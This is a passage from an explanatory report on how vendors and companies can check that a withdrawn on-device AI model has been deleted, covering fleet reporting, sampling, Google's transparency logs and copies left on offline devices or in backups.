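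Even an exact count of devices that have the new model, B, would not show how many no longer have the old one, A. An Android phone may hold both, and a Chrome installation can report a new version before it has deleted the old folder. A lack of usage reports doesn't prove deletion either, since a model unused for a month may still be on the disk. To count deletions, a vendor would need devices to send a separate report after deleting the model.

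A vendor can produce a count for a single update, as Microsoft did for ordinary Windows code in its April 2020 rollback, but Google hasn't published such a count for Gemini Nano in Chrome.

A company is better placed than a vendor to check that a model has gone, because it usually has an inventory of its own laptops. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a method for comparing AI features across such a fleet. The company starts with a list of expected devices. Each one sends regular authenticated signals and numbers its reports, so gaps are visible. A device that hasn't reported counts as missing, never as safe. Chung and Badhe designed the method for privacy audits and haven't tried it on real devices, but the rule about missing devices suits a model withdrawal equally well. If 4,850 of 5,000 laptops confirm the deletion, the company can look up who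 has the other 150.

The reporting software may also be wrong, so it makes sense to inspect some laptops directly. If 1% of a large fleet still had the model, the chance of finding no copies on 299 randomly chosen laptops would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1% have it. The sample has to include the missing laptops, though, or the result applies only to the ones that were easy to reach.

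### What public logs cover

Google publishes transparency logs that let outsiders check some of the software on an Android phone. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google promises a log entry for every production Google app released after 1 May 2026. The scheme also covers the parts of Android that Google updates separately. A different log, described in *Pixel Binary Transparency*, covers complete system images for the Pixel 6 and later.

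Google says each entry in the app log contains the file's fingerprint, the type of fingerprint, the app's package name and its version number. To check an app, a researcher can follow Google's instructions to copy its file from the phone, compute the fingerprint and look for a matching entry.

The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left at the top. Changing any old entry would change the top fingerprint. The first version of the app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in 2026. Proving that one app is in a tree of that size takes at most 21 fingerprints, because 21 rounds of pairing can cover 2²¹ entries, slightly more than 2 million. Nobody has to download the whole log.

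Google's descriptions of these logs don't mention separately downloaded model files. A researcher should be able to confirm that a phone has a genuine copy of the AICore app, but not which weights AICore has downloaded. Google also doesn't say whether the log checks in Private Compute Services cover Gemini Nano.

If Google deleted a model through an update to AICore, the log should contain the new version of the app, but it wouldn't show what the update did or how many phones had installed it. Nobody can remove an entry from the log, so a withdrawal wouldn't appear as a missing entry either. An older log for system services still contains a test entry that Google added by mistake and can't delete.

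Outsiders may have even less evidence on other platforms. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek writes from Google's side that no other consumer operating system has adopted this level of transparency. This is a competitor's judgement of Apple and Microsoft, and it concerns system software rather than models in particular.

### Devices and copies out of reach

A phone that stays offline keeps its model. Google advertises that Gemini Nano's features work in Airplane mode, so a phone left in a drawer for two years could run a withdrawn version before it contacts a server.

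Devices with paused updates may still contact the vendor regularly, so the vendor may be able to count them as holding the old version. In a company, an administrator can usually lift the pause. Until the pause ends, the old model can keep working normally.

Disk images and backups can bring a model back after every check has passed. If a company sets up new laptops from a master image made in March, each one starts with the model from March. Restoring an old virtual machine or a full backup can do the same. Chung and Badhe keep backups within the scope of a deletion check and list any exceptions openly. For a withdrawn model, that means recording which images and backups contain it and when they expire, and repeating the checks after any restoration.

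If someone has moved the weights out of the managed folder to another computer, the original device will correctly report that it has no model. An organisation can search for files with the same fingerprint, but this finds only exact copies in storage it controls.
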